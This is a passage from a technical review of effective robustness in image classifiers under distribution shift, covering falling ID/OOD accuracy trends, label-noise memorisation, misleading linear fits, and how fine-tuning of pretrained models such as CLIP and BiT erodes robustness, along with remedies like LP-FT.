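A line can also slope downwards when models use a shortcut that works on the ID pictures but fails on the OOD ones. Suppose a classifier has to tell two kinds of animal apart, and the background predicts the correct animal in 95% of ID pictures but only 5% of OOD pictures. The classifier uses the background for some share of pictures and the animal itself for the rest.

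| Share decided by background | Accuracy when looking at the animal (%) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 50% | 80 | 87.5 | 42.5 |
| 50% | 90 | 92.5 | 47.5 |
| 100% | any | 95.0 | 5.0 |

If all the baseline models use the background half the time and differ only in how well they recognise animals, their accuracies lie exactly on a rising line, with OOD accuracy 45 points below ID accuracy. The model in the first row has 80% ID accuracy, so this line predicts 35% OOD accuracy. Its ρ is +45, which correctly shows that it does something the baseline models don't.

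Now suppose the baseline models all recognise animals equally well, at 80%, and differ in how much they use the background. Their accuracies lie exactly on a falling line, with OOD accuracy dropping five points for every extra point of ID accuracy. The same first-row model is on this line, so its ρ is zero. Here ρ is precise but misleading, because the baseline already contains the difference in robustness we want to measure. Real collections of models probably vary in both respects, which could produce a rising line, a falling one or a cloud.

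Teney and colleagues looked for falling trends on five more datasets and found them, to different extents, on four. They used ordinary training and common variations on it, such as class balancing and mixup, ran every experiment with ten seeds, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. One dataset was waterbirds, where models must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the training pictures mostly show each kind against its usual background. On this dataset and on WildTime-arXiv, whose data shifts over time, the epoch with the best ID accuracy often wasn't the one with the best OOD accuracy. The same trade-off appeared between training methods.

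Teney and colleagues also proved that a falling trend can arise in a model as simple as linear regression. If a feature's relation to the target changes enough under the shift, adding it to the model lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error. The proof does not show how often falling trends occur. Teney and colleagues say that their frequency is hard to estimate, partly because studies that select models by ID accuracy would tend to miss them.

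### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can turn a rising trend between ID and OOD accuracy into a falling one. A model that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones. The features that identify the true class don't help it do this, so it has to put weight on irrelevant features. If the shift changes those features, OOD accuracy can fall while ID accuracy continues to rise.

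*Accuracy on the wrong line* tests the effect of wrong labels on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether a digit is below 5 and the colour gives a partly reliable clue. The models were small networks of different widths, all trained until they fitted every label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

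A larger experiment used FMoW satellite images. The training set had an artificial shortcut, because 90% of its pictures followed a fixed pairing between the region of the world and the type of building or site. The OOD test set was the usual one from later years. About 400 networks, fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, gave these results:

- With label noise at a rate of 0.5 and every training label memorised, the trend was falling.
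- With correct labels, also fully fitted, it was rising.
- With noisy labels that the models hadn't fully memorised, for example because training stopped early, it was rising but weaker.
- With noisy labels and no regional shortcut, there was almost no correlation.

Neither the shortcut nor the wrong labels alone were therefore enough to reverse the trend. A noise rate of one half is very high, so the experiment is better evidence that the reversal can happen than that it does happen in carefully labelled datasets.

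The same work simulates data with 300 features, only one of which is informative. With 20% of the labels flipped, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas Miller and colleagues found that larger training sets moved CIFAR-10 models up the line. Larger training sets contain more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier puts weight on more irrelevant features. If each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.1 and the shift moves it by 0.25, the classifier's score changes by 0.5 with 20 such features and by 2.5 with 100, which is enough to change many more predictions.

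However, the simulation builds a separate shift for each trained classifier, pushing every irrelevant feature in the direction that hurts that classifier most. The classifiers are therefore tested on different OOD data, and ρ isn't defined in the ordinary sense. In a further test, the trend stayed inverse when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction and became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. The satellite experiment doesn't have this weakness, since it tests all its models on the same OOD images.

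In the satellite case one can calculate ρ, but a baseline fitted only to models that memorised wrong labels would be misleading. It would predict higher OOD accuracy for models with lower ID accuracy, and so would penalise a robust model for having low ID accuracy. Anyone building a baseline from models trained on noisy data should report the models' training accuracy and separately plot those that fit every label.

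### High R² without a useful line

In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) describe a misleadingly good fit on tabular data instead of images. They trained 934 model configurations on data from California to predict whether working adults earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. They then trained the same configurations on text embeddings of the data. To make each embedding, a program writes a row of the table as a sentence, and a language model converts the sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers.

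Many models trained on embeddings gave everyone the same answer, including 61.6% of the configurations in one comparison between California and Puerto Rico. Models that give the same single answer all have the same accuracy, which is the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so they fall on the same point in the plot. R² was much higher than for the models trained on the original tables, but the models that still distinguished between people were nowhere near a line.

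A straight line can fit the models closely and still be a misleading baseline. Suppose 40% of the models work normally, with ID accuracies around 80% and OOD accuracies around 70%, standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, and no correlation between the two. The other 60% give the same answer for every input, and all score 60% ID and 85% OOD. A line fitted to these percentages has an R² of 0.93 and a slope of −0.75, but it only connects two clusters. If a normal model's ID accuracy improves by four points and its OOD accuracy stays the same, the predicted OOD accuracy falls by three points and ρ rises by three, although the model is no better under the shift.

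In Puerto Rico, the single-answer models looked like some of the best because most people there earn less than $50,000. Using macro F1 instead of accuracy exposed part of the problem, but Mattioli and colleagues still found misleading correlations. Counting how often each model gives each answer directly identifies the models that give only one, which can then be left out.

R² has two further weaknesses. A few very inaccurate models can inflate it, and it is just as high for a falling line as for a rising one. Yu and colleagues illustrate both problems with methods that predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled data. They compare R² with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and runs from −1 to 1. In one case, a few very inaccurate models raised R² to 0.912, although the rank correlation was only 0.475. In another, the line fell, and R² was 0.881 while the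 rank correlation was −0.911. Their plots don't have ID accuracy on the horizontal axis, but both problems apply equally to a baseline for ρ. A paper should therefore report the rank correlation alongside the fitted line.

Even when the overall trend holds, better models can also do worse on a particular group of pictures. Teney and colleagues mention one such subset of CIFAR-10 pictures, CIFAR-10-Neg, which Kaplun and co-authors identified. Suppose one model has 80% ID accuracy and another has 90%. From the first model to the second, accuracy rises from 70% to 82% on nine-tenths of the OOD pictures but falls from 50% to 40% on the remaining tenth. Overall OOD accuracy still rises from 68% to 77.8%. Both models can lie exactly on the fitted line, with a ρ of zero. Here ρ is well defined but misleading for anyone who cares about the smaller group.

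Such groups can be an artifact of how the pictures were chosen. Even on ordinary test sets, weaker models get some pictures right that stronger ones miss. If someone groups those pictures after seeing the models' answers, accuracy on the group will fall as overall accuracy rises. The finding is more convincing if the group is defined independently of the answers, such as by hospital or type of background, or if the trend also appears in models that weren't used to choose the pictures. One can then fit a separate baseline for the group and report its ρ next to the overall one.

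### Does a strong line mark an easy shift?

Teney and colleagues argue that a strong positive correlation is typical of small shifts, such as that from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. With larger shifts, more of the features models learned become misleading, and the correlation may weaken or reverse. If so, the test sets on which ρ is easiest to calculate may be the least suited to testing whether models depend on shortcuts.

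To make this objection more precise, suppose that in the animal example the background gives the right answer for 85% of the OOD pictures instead of 5%, so the shortcut is weaker than in training but still useful. A model that uses it half the time and recognises animals with 80% accuracy then scores 87.5% on the ID pictures and 82.5% on the OOD ones. A model that ignores the background scores 80% on both. If models differ only in how much they use the background, their accuracies form a rising line and every ρ is zero. Using the shortcut raises OOD accuracy here, and would lower it only if the background were less reliable than looking at the animal, which means right less than 80% of the time.

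Results on coloured digits agree with this. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) considers three groups of digits. Colour correlates with the label at +90% and +80% in the first two groups, and the relation is reversed in the third, at −90%. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two groups and poor accuracy on the third. Adding a group at +70% left a large gap between the worst and median accuracy, while adding one at −80% made the gap much smaller. A method's apparent robustness thus depended heavily on whether the collection included a second reversed group, and a benchmark with no reversed groups would have missed the failure.

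Teney and colleagues describe their ordering of shifts by size as informal. A strong line doesn't mean a small loss of accuracy. In the first version of the animal example, models that all used the background half the time lost 45 points and still formed a perfect line. The line shows that the models in the sample lose accuracy in a similar way. They may all depend on the same shortcut, in which case a model that avoided it would have a large positive ρ.

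Some shifts that matter in practice also have a strong line, such as the change to later years' satellite images in FMoW. Results for one method in *ODP-Bench* give a rough idea of how common strong lines are. The method predicts accuracy from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data, and it relies on agreement following the same kind of line as accuracy. Its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true accuracies on 20 of the 29 OOD datasets. The correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 but −0.637 on Camelyon17. On the benchmark's three datasets built around a group for which a shortcut fails, the highest correlation was 0.473.

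This is indirect evidence, because the method can succeed when the relation between the accuracies is curved and can fail for reasons unrelated to that relation. Researchers also chose the datasets, so 20 out of 29 isn't an estimate of how often people encounter such shifts. Still, the result suggests that regular shifts are common among the tests in use and that reversed shortcuts are a frequent exception.

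The objection therefore limits what a ρ of zero can show. On next year's satellite images, it is good evidence that a technique adds no OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts, but it is no evidence about how the model would perform if a shortcut reversed. Testing that requires OOD data in which the suspected shortcut is associated with the wrong label. On such data, the accuracies of individual models may be more informative than any fitted line.

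## How pretrained models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning

Pretrained models are among the few that lie clearly above the fitted line, but many fall back to it when fine-tuned (trained further on data for a particular task). Papers call this a loss of robustness, but they use the phrase for three different changes. The table shows all three for a hypothetical model that starts with 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.2% on ImageNetV2, 5.0 points above the line from the earlier worked example.

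| What happens during fine-tuning | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70 | 62.2 | +5.0 | |
| OOD accuracy rises, but the model returns to the line | 80 | 68.8 | 0.0 | +6.6 |
| OOD accuracy falls | 80 | 60.0 | −8.8 | −2.2 |
| The predicted drop gets smaller | 90 | 85.3 | +3.0 | +23.1 |

A model that returns to the line while its OOD accuracy rises classifies both test sets better than before. It has lost only its advantage over ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. If OOD accuracy falls, the fine-tuned model is a worse choice for the shifted pictures than the model it came from. The last row shows no practical loss. The line predicts a drop of 12.8 points at 70% ID accuracy and 7.7 points at 90%, and the model avoids 39% of the drop both times. Its ρ shrinks only because the predicted drop is smaller.

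### Measuring ρ after every epoch

Andreassen and colleagues measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch of fine-tuning, whereas researchers usually test a model once, when training is over. They fine-tuned some models on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test set, and others on ImageNet, with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R as the shifted sets.

The models came from two groups:

- Six networks with weights already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-11 with batch normalisation and Wide-ResNet-50-2. The team fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, five times each.
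- Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of ResNets in three sizes. Their makers had pretrained them on ordinary ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k or on Google's JFT collection. Here the team usually froze the network and trained only a new final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores.

Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the new final layer, so at first the model's accuracy is near chance and ρ is close to zero. As ID accuracy rises, the pretrained models move above the line. Their ρ peaks partway through fine-tuning and then declines, although accuracy is still rising on both the ID and the shifted pictures. This is the first kind of loss in the table above, where the model improves on the shifted pictures but returns to the line.

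By the time training converges, ρ has almost disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The largest BiT model ends about one point above the ImageNetV2 line, but a value that small is at the edge of the noise for a single model. The same fine-tuned model, with the same ImageNet weights in its final layer, stays above the line on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, where its accuracy levels off at around 60% on each. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why these two test sets behave differently from ImageNetV2. Their main result, that effective robustness disappears at convergence, therefore shouldn't be extended to every shift.

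The peak in effective robustness during fine-tuning depends on pretraining. To check whether any half-trained network would lie above a line fitted to fully trained ones, the team trained the same six architectures on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 250 epochs. None of them had significant effective robustness at any point. Neither did a BiT network trained from random weights, on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, though the compute required limited the team to a single run for each.

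The BiT comparison has a weakness, because the pretrained network trained only a new final layer, while the randomly initialized one trained every layer. The results from the six smaller networks resolve this problem. The team fine-tuned each network both ways, training only the final layer or the whole network, and found about the same ρ, with higher final accuracy when the whole network was trained. Changing the learning rate or replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error also gave similar curves. Larger networks generally had higher peaks.

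### How much of the peak comes from the scale

The baseline predicts only a small drop when accuracy is near chance or near 100%, so ρ can rise and fall even if a model always avoids the same share of the drop. Andreassen and colleagues fitted a line from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 with a slope of 0.8318 and an intercept of −0.4736 in logits. The table applies this line to a hypothetical model that always avoids 30% of the predicted drop.

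| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracy (%) | Predicted drop (points) | ρ of the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 30 | 23.5 | 6.5 | +1.9 |
| 70 | 55.8 | 14.2 | +4.3 |
| 90 | 79.5 | 10.5 | +3.2 |
| 98 | 94.1 | 3.9 | +1.2 |

The resulting curve has a peak, even though the share of the predicted drop that the model recovers has not changed. Andreassen and colleagues noticed this and replotted their results using that share. The peak largely disappeared, and the share mostly declined slowly from early in fine-tuning.

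The position of the peak depends partly on the shape of the baseline, so the peak is not evidence that something special happens to the network at that point. But the decline is more than an effect of scale, because a model that kept a constant share would still have a positive ρ at the end of fine-tuning. On ImageNetV2, the line predicts a drop of 9.8 points for a model with 85% ID accuracy. That leaves plenty of room for a positive ρ, but the fine-tuned models mostly show little or none.

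### Size and diversity of the pretraining data

To vary the amount of pretraining data, Andreassen and colleagues took BiT models that another group had pretrained on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The peak in ρ rose with the number of pretraining images up to 32 million, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that the plateau comes from the fixed pretraining budget. Every model was pretrained for the same number of steps, so those with the most images saw each one fewer times.

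Taori and colleagues had found no such effect with random fractions of ImageNet, which come from the same source as the ID test set. In the JFT experiment, the extra pictures came from a different source than the fine-tuning task, and Andreassen and colleagues think the quantity of data matters only when the sources differ.

They also compared pretraining on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT. These datasets differ in both size and diversity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. In general, the larger and more diverse the dataset, the higher the peak effective robustness. The smallest BiT network was an exception. When pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, it had a higher peak than when pretrained on either larger dataset, and a higher peak than the two bigger networks pretrained on ImageNet. The team couldn't tell whether this was a real effect of combining a small network with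 a small dataset or an accident of how its makers had pretrained it.

An intermediate stage of training can remove some of a pretrained model's effective robustness before fine-tuning on the final task begins. Two versions of BiT were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but one was then also trained on ordinary ImageNet. During fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the version with the extra stage reached a peak effective robustness about one point lower. Developers commonly release a pretrained model only after fine-tuning it on ImageNet, so a downloaded model may show little effective robustness even if pretraining originally gave it a good deal.

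### Easy and hard fine-tuning examples

The pictures used for fine-tuning affect ρ too. Andreassen and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by C-score, a measure of how difficult an example is for neural networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random pictures, with 500 from each class.

Training on hard images gave the highest ρ on CIFAR-10.1 but the worst in-distribution accuracy. Training on easy images gave the lowest ρ, and training on a random selection gave the best in-distribution accuracy. Each condition had only one run, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance.

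The same ordering appeared in networks that started from random weights, so the benefit of hard pictures can't come only from protecting what a network learned in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues offer two explanations. Training on hard pictures may bring the training data closer to the shifted test set, since earlier work suggests that CIFAR-10.1 contains more difficult pictures than CIFAR-10. Alternatively, hard pictures may be more varied. If the first explanation is right, the benefit shouldn't carry over to a shift that makes pictures different without making them harder, but Andreassen and colleagues didn't test this.

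### Pictures that only the robust models get right

A positive ρ in the middle of training doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything unusual. Suppose someone classifies each image with one of two ordinary models on the ImageNetV2 line, chosen with equal probability, whose ID accuracies are 60% and 85%. This mixture has 72.5% ID accuracy and 61.2% OOD accuracy, which is 1.2 points above the line. Andreassen and colleagues describe such mixtures and note that they can't combine high ρ with high ID accuracy. A half-trained network might conceivably resemble such a mixture if it has learned some classes well and others badly.

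The individual predictions are evidence against this. Every model in the ImageNet testbed mislabelled the same 4.8% of the ImageNet validation pictures, or about 2,400 of them. The best BiT model, stopped at its highest ρ, correctly labelled 237 of these, or 10%. Random guessing among the 1,000 labels would get two or three right. A mixture of testbed models would get none right, because it can only be right where one of its members is. OpenAI's CLIP, used as a zero-shot model, correctly labelled about 8%.

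The 237 pictures come from 198 classes, with at most three from any class, so the model didn't just learn a few classes that the other models hadn't. The team looked through all 237 pictures and saw no pattern.

They also measured dominance probability, the share of pictures that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It was higher for the BiT model at its peak and for zero-shot CLIP than for any of the testbed models. After the BiT model converged, its dominance probabilities were similar to those of the testbed models, so fine-tuning had made its mistakes more like theirs.

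This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the line, which requires models to make similar mistakes and the shift to be small in a particular sense. The second condition still held for the robust models, with 99.8% of the patterns of right and wrong answers inside the expected limits. The robust models left the line because their mistakes were unlike those of other models.

But unusual mistakes aren't enough for a high ρ. After adaptation to ImageNet, a CLIP model had a ρ of about zero on ImageNetV2, but its average dominance probability was slightly higher than that of the converged BiT model. It still got some pictures right that other models got wrong, but this no longer raised its accuracy under the shift above the baseline. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that such models could be useful in ensembles, which combine several models' answers and benefit when their mistakes differ.

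### Attempts to stop the loss

The model may lose effective robustness because it forgets its pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with replay, which means continuing to train on the old task while training on the new one. They started with a ResNet-18 that had 69% accuracy on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Without replay, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, its ImageNet accuracy was still 63% at the end of fine-tuning.

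Replay prevented most of the forgetting, but it preserved no additional effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. The curves hardly differed between one, ten and a hundred batches of ImageNet images for every batch of CIFAR-10 images.

The BiT experiments help explain this result. The network was frozen, so its features could not have deteriorated, yet ρ still declined as the final layer learned to use them for the new task. Forgetting in the network may add to the loss of effective robustness in other cases, but the loss can occur without it.

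Several other ideas failed as well:

- Keeping the original final layer. The team matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet's 1,000, so that fine-tuning could start from the pretrained final layer instead of a random one. This made no significant difference to ρ at the end, with or without replay.
- Holding the final layer near its pretrained weights with a penalty. A weak penalty didn't help, and a strong one kept the model from reaching high ID accuracy.
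- Phasing out easy pictures. Training began with all of CIFAR-10 and ended with only the 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 hardest pictures. This had no effect on ρ at high ID accuracy.
- Switching to hard pictures late in training. This raised ρ but lowered ID accuracy.

These failures all concern one demanding goal, combining high ρ with high ID accuracy, and were mostly observed on a single small shift. Later methods, such as averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, have partly succeeded.

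### CLIP before and after adaptation to ImageNet

The best-known case of this loss is CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared two ways of using the same network on ImageNet. The zero-shot model uses the class names. The adapted model instead uses a logistic regression classifier fitted to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, without changing the features.

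The adapted model was 9.2 points more accurate on ImageNet, at 85.4%. Its average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. By test set, the changes were:

| Test set | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

The adapted CLIP model is less accurate than the original on sketches, renditions and household photographs, while its accuracy on the two sets of video frames didn't change significantly. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 went up, but by less than the 11.6 points the line would predict for an ordinary model whose ImageNet accuracy rises from 76.2% to 85.4%. Andreassen and colleagues plotted these CLIP results against their ImageNetV2 line and found that the adapted model had no effective robustness left.

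Radford and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 images per class. Effective robustness fell as the number of images grew, and the fully adapted model had very little. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched the zero-shot model's accuracy on ImageNet but was less accurate under the shifts. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the two models have equal ID accuracy, so neither the choice of fitted line nor the narrowing gap can explain the difference.

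However, the classifier fitted to 16 pictures per class discards the class names and learns each class from the pictures alone, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of ImageNet pictures. Some of the loss may come from discarding useful descriptions rather than from learning ImageNet's peculiarities.

Zero-shot CLIP's average effective robustness rose by 5 points when Radford and colleagues gave it each shifted dataset's own class names instead of translating its answers from ImageNet's classes. Most of the gain came from a few datasets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. A classifier with 1,000 fixed outputs can't switch to a new dataset's class names, so a fair comparison of CLIP before and after fine-tuning should use ImageNet's classes for both.

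### Is the zero-shot model's advantage real?

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether CLIP's advantage depends on captions by making a zero-shot model from an ordinary image classifier. They took a BiT model pretrained on JFT and used an existing table to translate its JFT labels into ImageNet labels. The resulting model had about the same effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. They conclude that zero-shot use accounts for a significant part of CLIP's effective robustness.

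Zero-shot use alone doesn't make a model effectively robust, however. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet images have no effective robustness, even when used zero-shot. Fang and colleagues likewise found that large gains come only from changing the training images. The zero-shot models with high ρ had learned from data other than ImageNet.

Part of their ρ may come from the mismatch between ImageNet and their training pictures. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces that mismatch, so ρ could fall even if the model generalised as well as before. With Shi and colleagues' second reference test set, the average ρ of fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on LAION was no lower than that of zero-shot ones, but the two groups contained different models, not the same ones before and after fine-tuning. The mismatch can't explain a fall in OOD accuracy itself,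 such as CLIP's 4.7-point drop on ImageNet-R.

Fine-tuning does not always remove all of the advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* tests many CLIP models, with different networks and pretraining sets, on five natural shifts. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness, but a significant amount remained for almost all of the pretraining sets. This conflicts less with the checkpoint study than it seems to, because the model in that study also kept some ρ on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Tests on ImageNetV2 alone will tend to show complete loss, while tests that include pictures further from ImageNet will tend to show partial loss.

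### Large pretraining sets and small fine-tuning sets

In the studies above, fine-tuning usually used a large dataset and raised or lowered OOD accuracy by a few points. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* reports much larger drops. It introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, renditions, household photographs and corrupted pictures. The procedure is to fine-tune a model on one of the eight, measure how much its accuracy changes on the other seven, and repeat this for each set. The score is the average change, which is an average relative robustness τ.

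The table gives results for one size of vision transformer. All four versions had a stage of ImageNet training before the benchmark began. The accuracies are averages over the shifted sets, calculated from the published results.

| Original pretraining data | Before (%) | After (%) | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's captioned pictures | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 |
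| LAION-2B, two billion captioned pictures | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 |

The two models with the most pretraining data had the highest OOD accuracy before fine-tuning and the lowest afterward. This drop was far more serious than CLIP's when it was adapted to ImageNet.

Captioned pretraining alone doesn't seem to be the cause. For a slightly coarser transformer used with CLIP's class names, the average τ fell as the pretraining set grew, from −7.3 with 100 million LAION pictures to −23.8 with 400 million and −33.0 with two billion. The unusual style of the fine-tuning pictures isn't the cause either. After fine-tuning on the 50,000 ordinary photographs of the ImageNet validation set, the LAION-2B model lost 16.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 32.5 on ImageNet-R, while the model pretrained on ImageNet alone gained slightly on both.

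The size of the fine-tuning set matters more. A LAION-2B model's accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted sets after fine-tuning on a few pictures per class from the ImageNet training set, and it fell less with more pictures. An experiment with photographs of 196 kinds of car gave a similar result. Average accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets fell from 48.7% to 4.8% for the LAION-2B model and from 38.6% to 28.6% for the model pretrained on 100 million pictures.

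The team doesn't know the mechanism. One middle layer changed especially strongly during fine-tuning, but freezing it increased the average loss to 50.1 points.

ImageNet-RIB provides less evidence about effective robustness as measured by ρ. It calculates a version of ρ that uses accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning dataset as ID accuracy. The averages were −17.6 for the model pretrained on ImageNet and −31.7 for the one pretrained on LAION-2B. But ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000, so a model fine-tuned on ImageNet-R is tested on 800 classes that were not in its fine-tuning data. This lowers every value, and the model that averaged −17.6 became more accurate on the shifted sets. The difference between the two averages is therefore more informative than their negative signs.

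The size of the collapse also depends heavily on the optimiser and learning rate. The results in the table come from stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. People who fine-tune CLIP usually use AdamW with a learning rate around 0.00001. With those settings, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points and the OpenAI model 5.7, and both still fitted the fine-tuning data almost perfectly. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, every model lost at least 30 points, including those pretrained on ImageNet data.

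Even with the gentler settings, the two models with the most pretraining data lost the most, while those pretrained on ImageNet data changed by no more than three points. The LAION-2B model is still more accurate on the shifted sets than the model pretrained on ImageNet alone. It averages about 57% after losing 4.8 points, while the ImageNet model started at 42.7% and so ends at no more than 46%. For shifted pictures, the LAION-2B model, fine-tuned gently, is the better choice of the two.

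## Fine-tuning methods that try to keep effective robustness

Gentler training settings reduce the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning, but they don't explain why it happens. Several teams have proposed causes and designed a fine-tuning method to remove each one. These methods also test the proposed causes, since removing a real cause should preserve effective robustness.

A method succeeds fully if its model has a positive ρ, is more accurate under the shift than a plainly fine-tuned model (a positive τ), and is at least as accurate as that model on ID data. Plain fine-tuning means training all the image network's weights on labelled pictures. Most papers on these methods report only accuracies. Subtracting these gives τ, and for ImageNetV2 the line from the earlier worked example gives an estimate of ρ.

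### How a random output layer distorts good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared plain fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the output layer. Averaged over ten shifts, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower OOD accuracy (59.3% against 66.2%).

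Kumar and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's loss of robustness to the random weights with which the output layer, or head, usually starts. A random head makes wrong predictions even when the pretrained features are good, and training corrects these errors by changing the head and the features together. The features change most for inputs like the training data. The head then fits the changed features and works badly on inputs whose features changed less. They call this feature distortion.

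They prove that it happens in a two-layer linear network. The first layer B turns an input x into features Bx, and the head v combines the features into a prediction v·Bx. With squared error, the gradient for B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

where the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs. The X at the end makes every update to B a combination of training inputs, so B never changes in directions perpendicular to all of them.

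A small example shows the harm. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found exactly the right feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head is a single number v, and its best value is 1. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero, so training only has to make v·b₁ equal 1, and b₂ stays at 1. If training proceeds in very small steps, b₁² − v² also stays constant, which determines where it ends:

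| Starting head v | Final b₁ | Final v | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

The correct prediction is 1 in both columns. Every model is right on the ID input, but only the one that started with the correct head is right on the other input. Stopping early doesn't help, because the prediction for (0, 1) always equals v, which climbs from 0 to 0.79 in the first row without reaching 1.

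For the general case, the theorem gives a lower bound that holds at every moment of training:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w is the vector of correct overall weights, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. σ is the smallest mean square of the OOD inputs along any direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from training. φ measures the mismatch between the starting head and the best one. With perfect features and a random head, the bound is above zero, whereas linear probing has no OOD error. If φ is zero, the bound no longer rules out zero OOD error. The bound is also uninformative when the pretrained features are poor, because a large ε makes the right-hand side negative.

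### Training the output layer first

The remedy, known as LP-FT, is to train the head alone and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the small example, fine-tuning then starts at v = 1, where there is no error left to correct. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion applies only when the features are perfect, in which case linear probing alone would be enough, so the evidence for using LP-FT comes from experiments.

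LP-FT averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD over the ten shifts, beating both alternatives on each measure. The most useful comparison for ρ uses CLIP on ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning and LP-FT both reached 81.7% ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, plain fine-tuning averaged 48.1%, and the published averages imply about 60.6% for LP-FT. Because ID accuracy is equal, the 12.5-point difference is both τ and the gain in ρ. The difference comes from a single run of each method.

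Kumar and colleagues also tested their explanation. On pictures of 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of ID pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves ID features more than OOD ones and that LP-FT moves both less. But the first difference was only 13%, so the total movement may matter more than the mismatch. Early stopping didn't solve the problem, as the theory also predicts. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen on the OOD test data, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

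The theory applies only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the shifted animal pictures (71% vs. 66%). It was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% vs. 82.7%). However, fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT all fall within about 0.6 points of the checkpoint study's baseline for CIFAR-10.1, so their OOD accuracies on that dataset differ because their ID accuracies differ.

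A random head can't be the whole cause. CLIP's class names provide a good head before any training, and Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from that head in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Plain fine-tuning still lowered their model's average accuracy on the same four ImageNet shifts from 59.4% to 54.9%. Kumar's team got 48.1% starting from a random head, so the better head seems to prevent about three-fifths of the loss, although the two teams also used different training settings. Andreassen and colleagues also saw ρ decline while the network was frozen and its features couldn't change.

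### Averaging the weights from before and after

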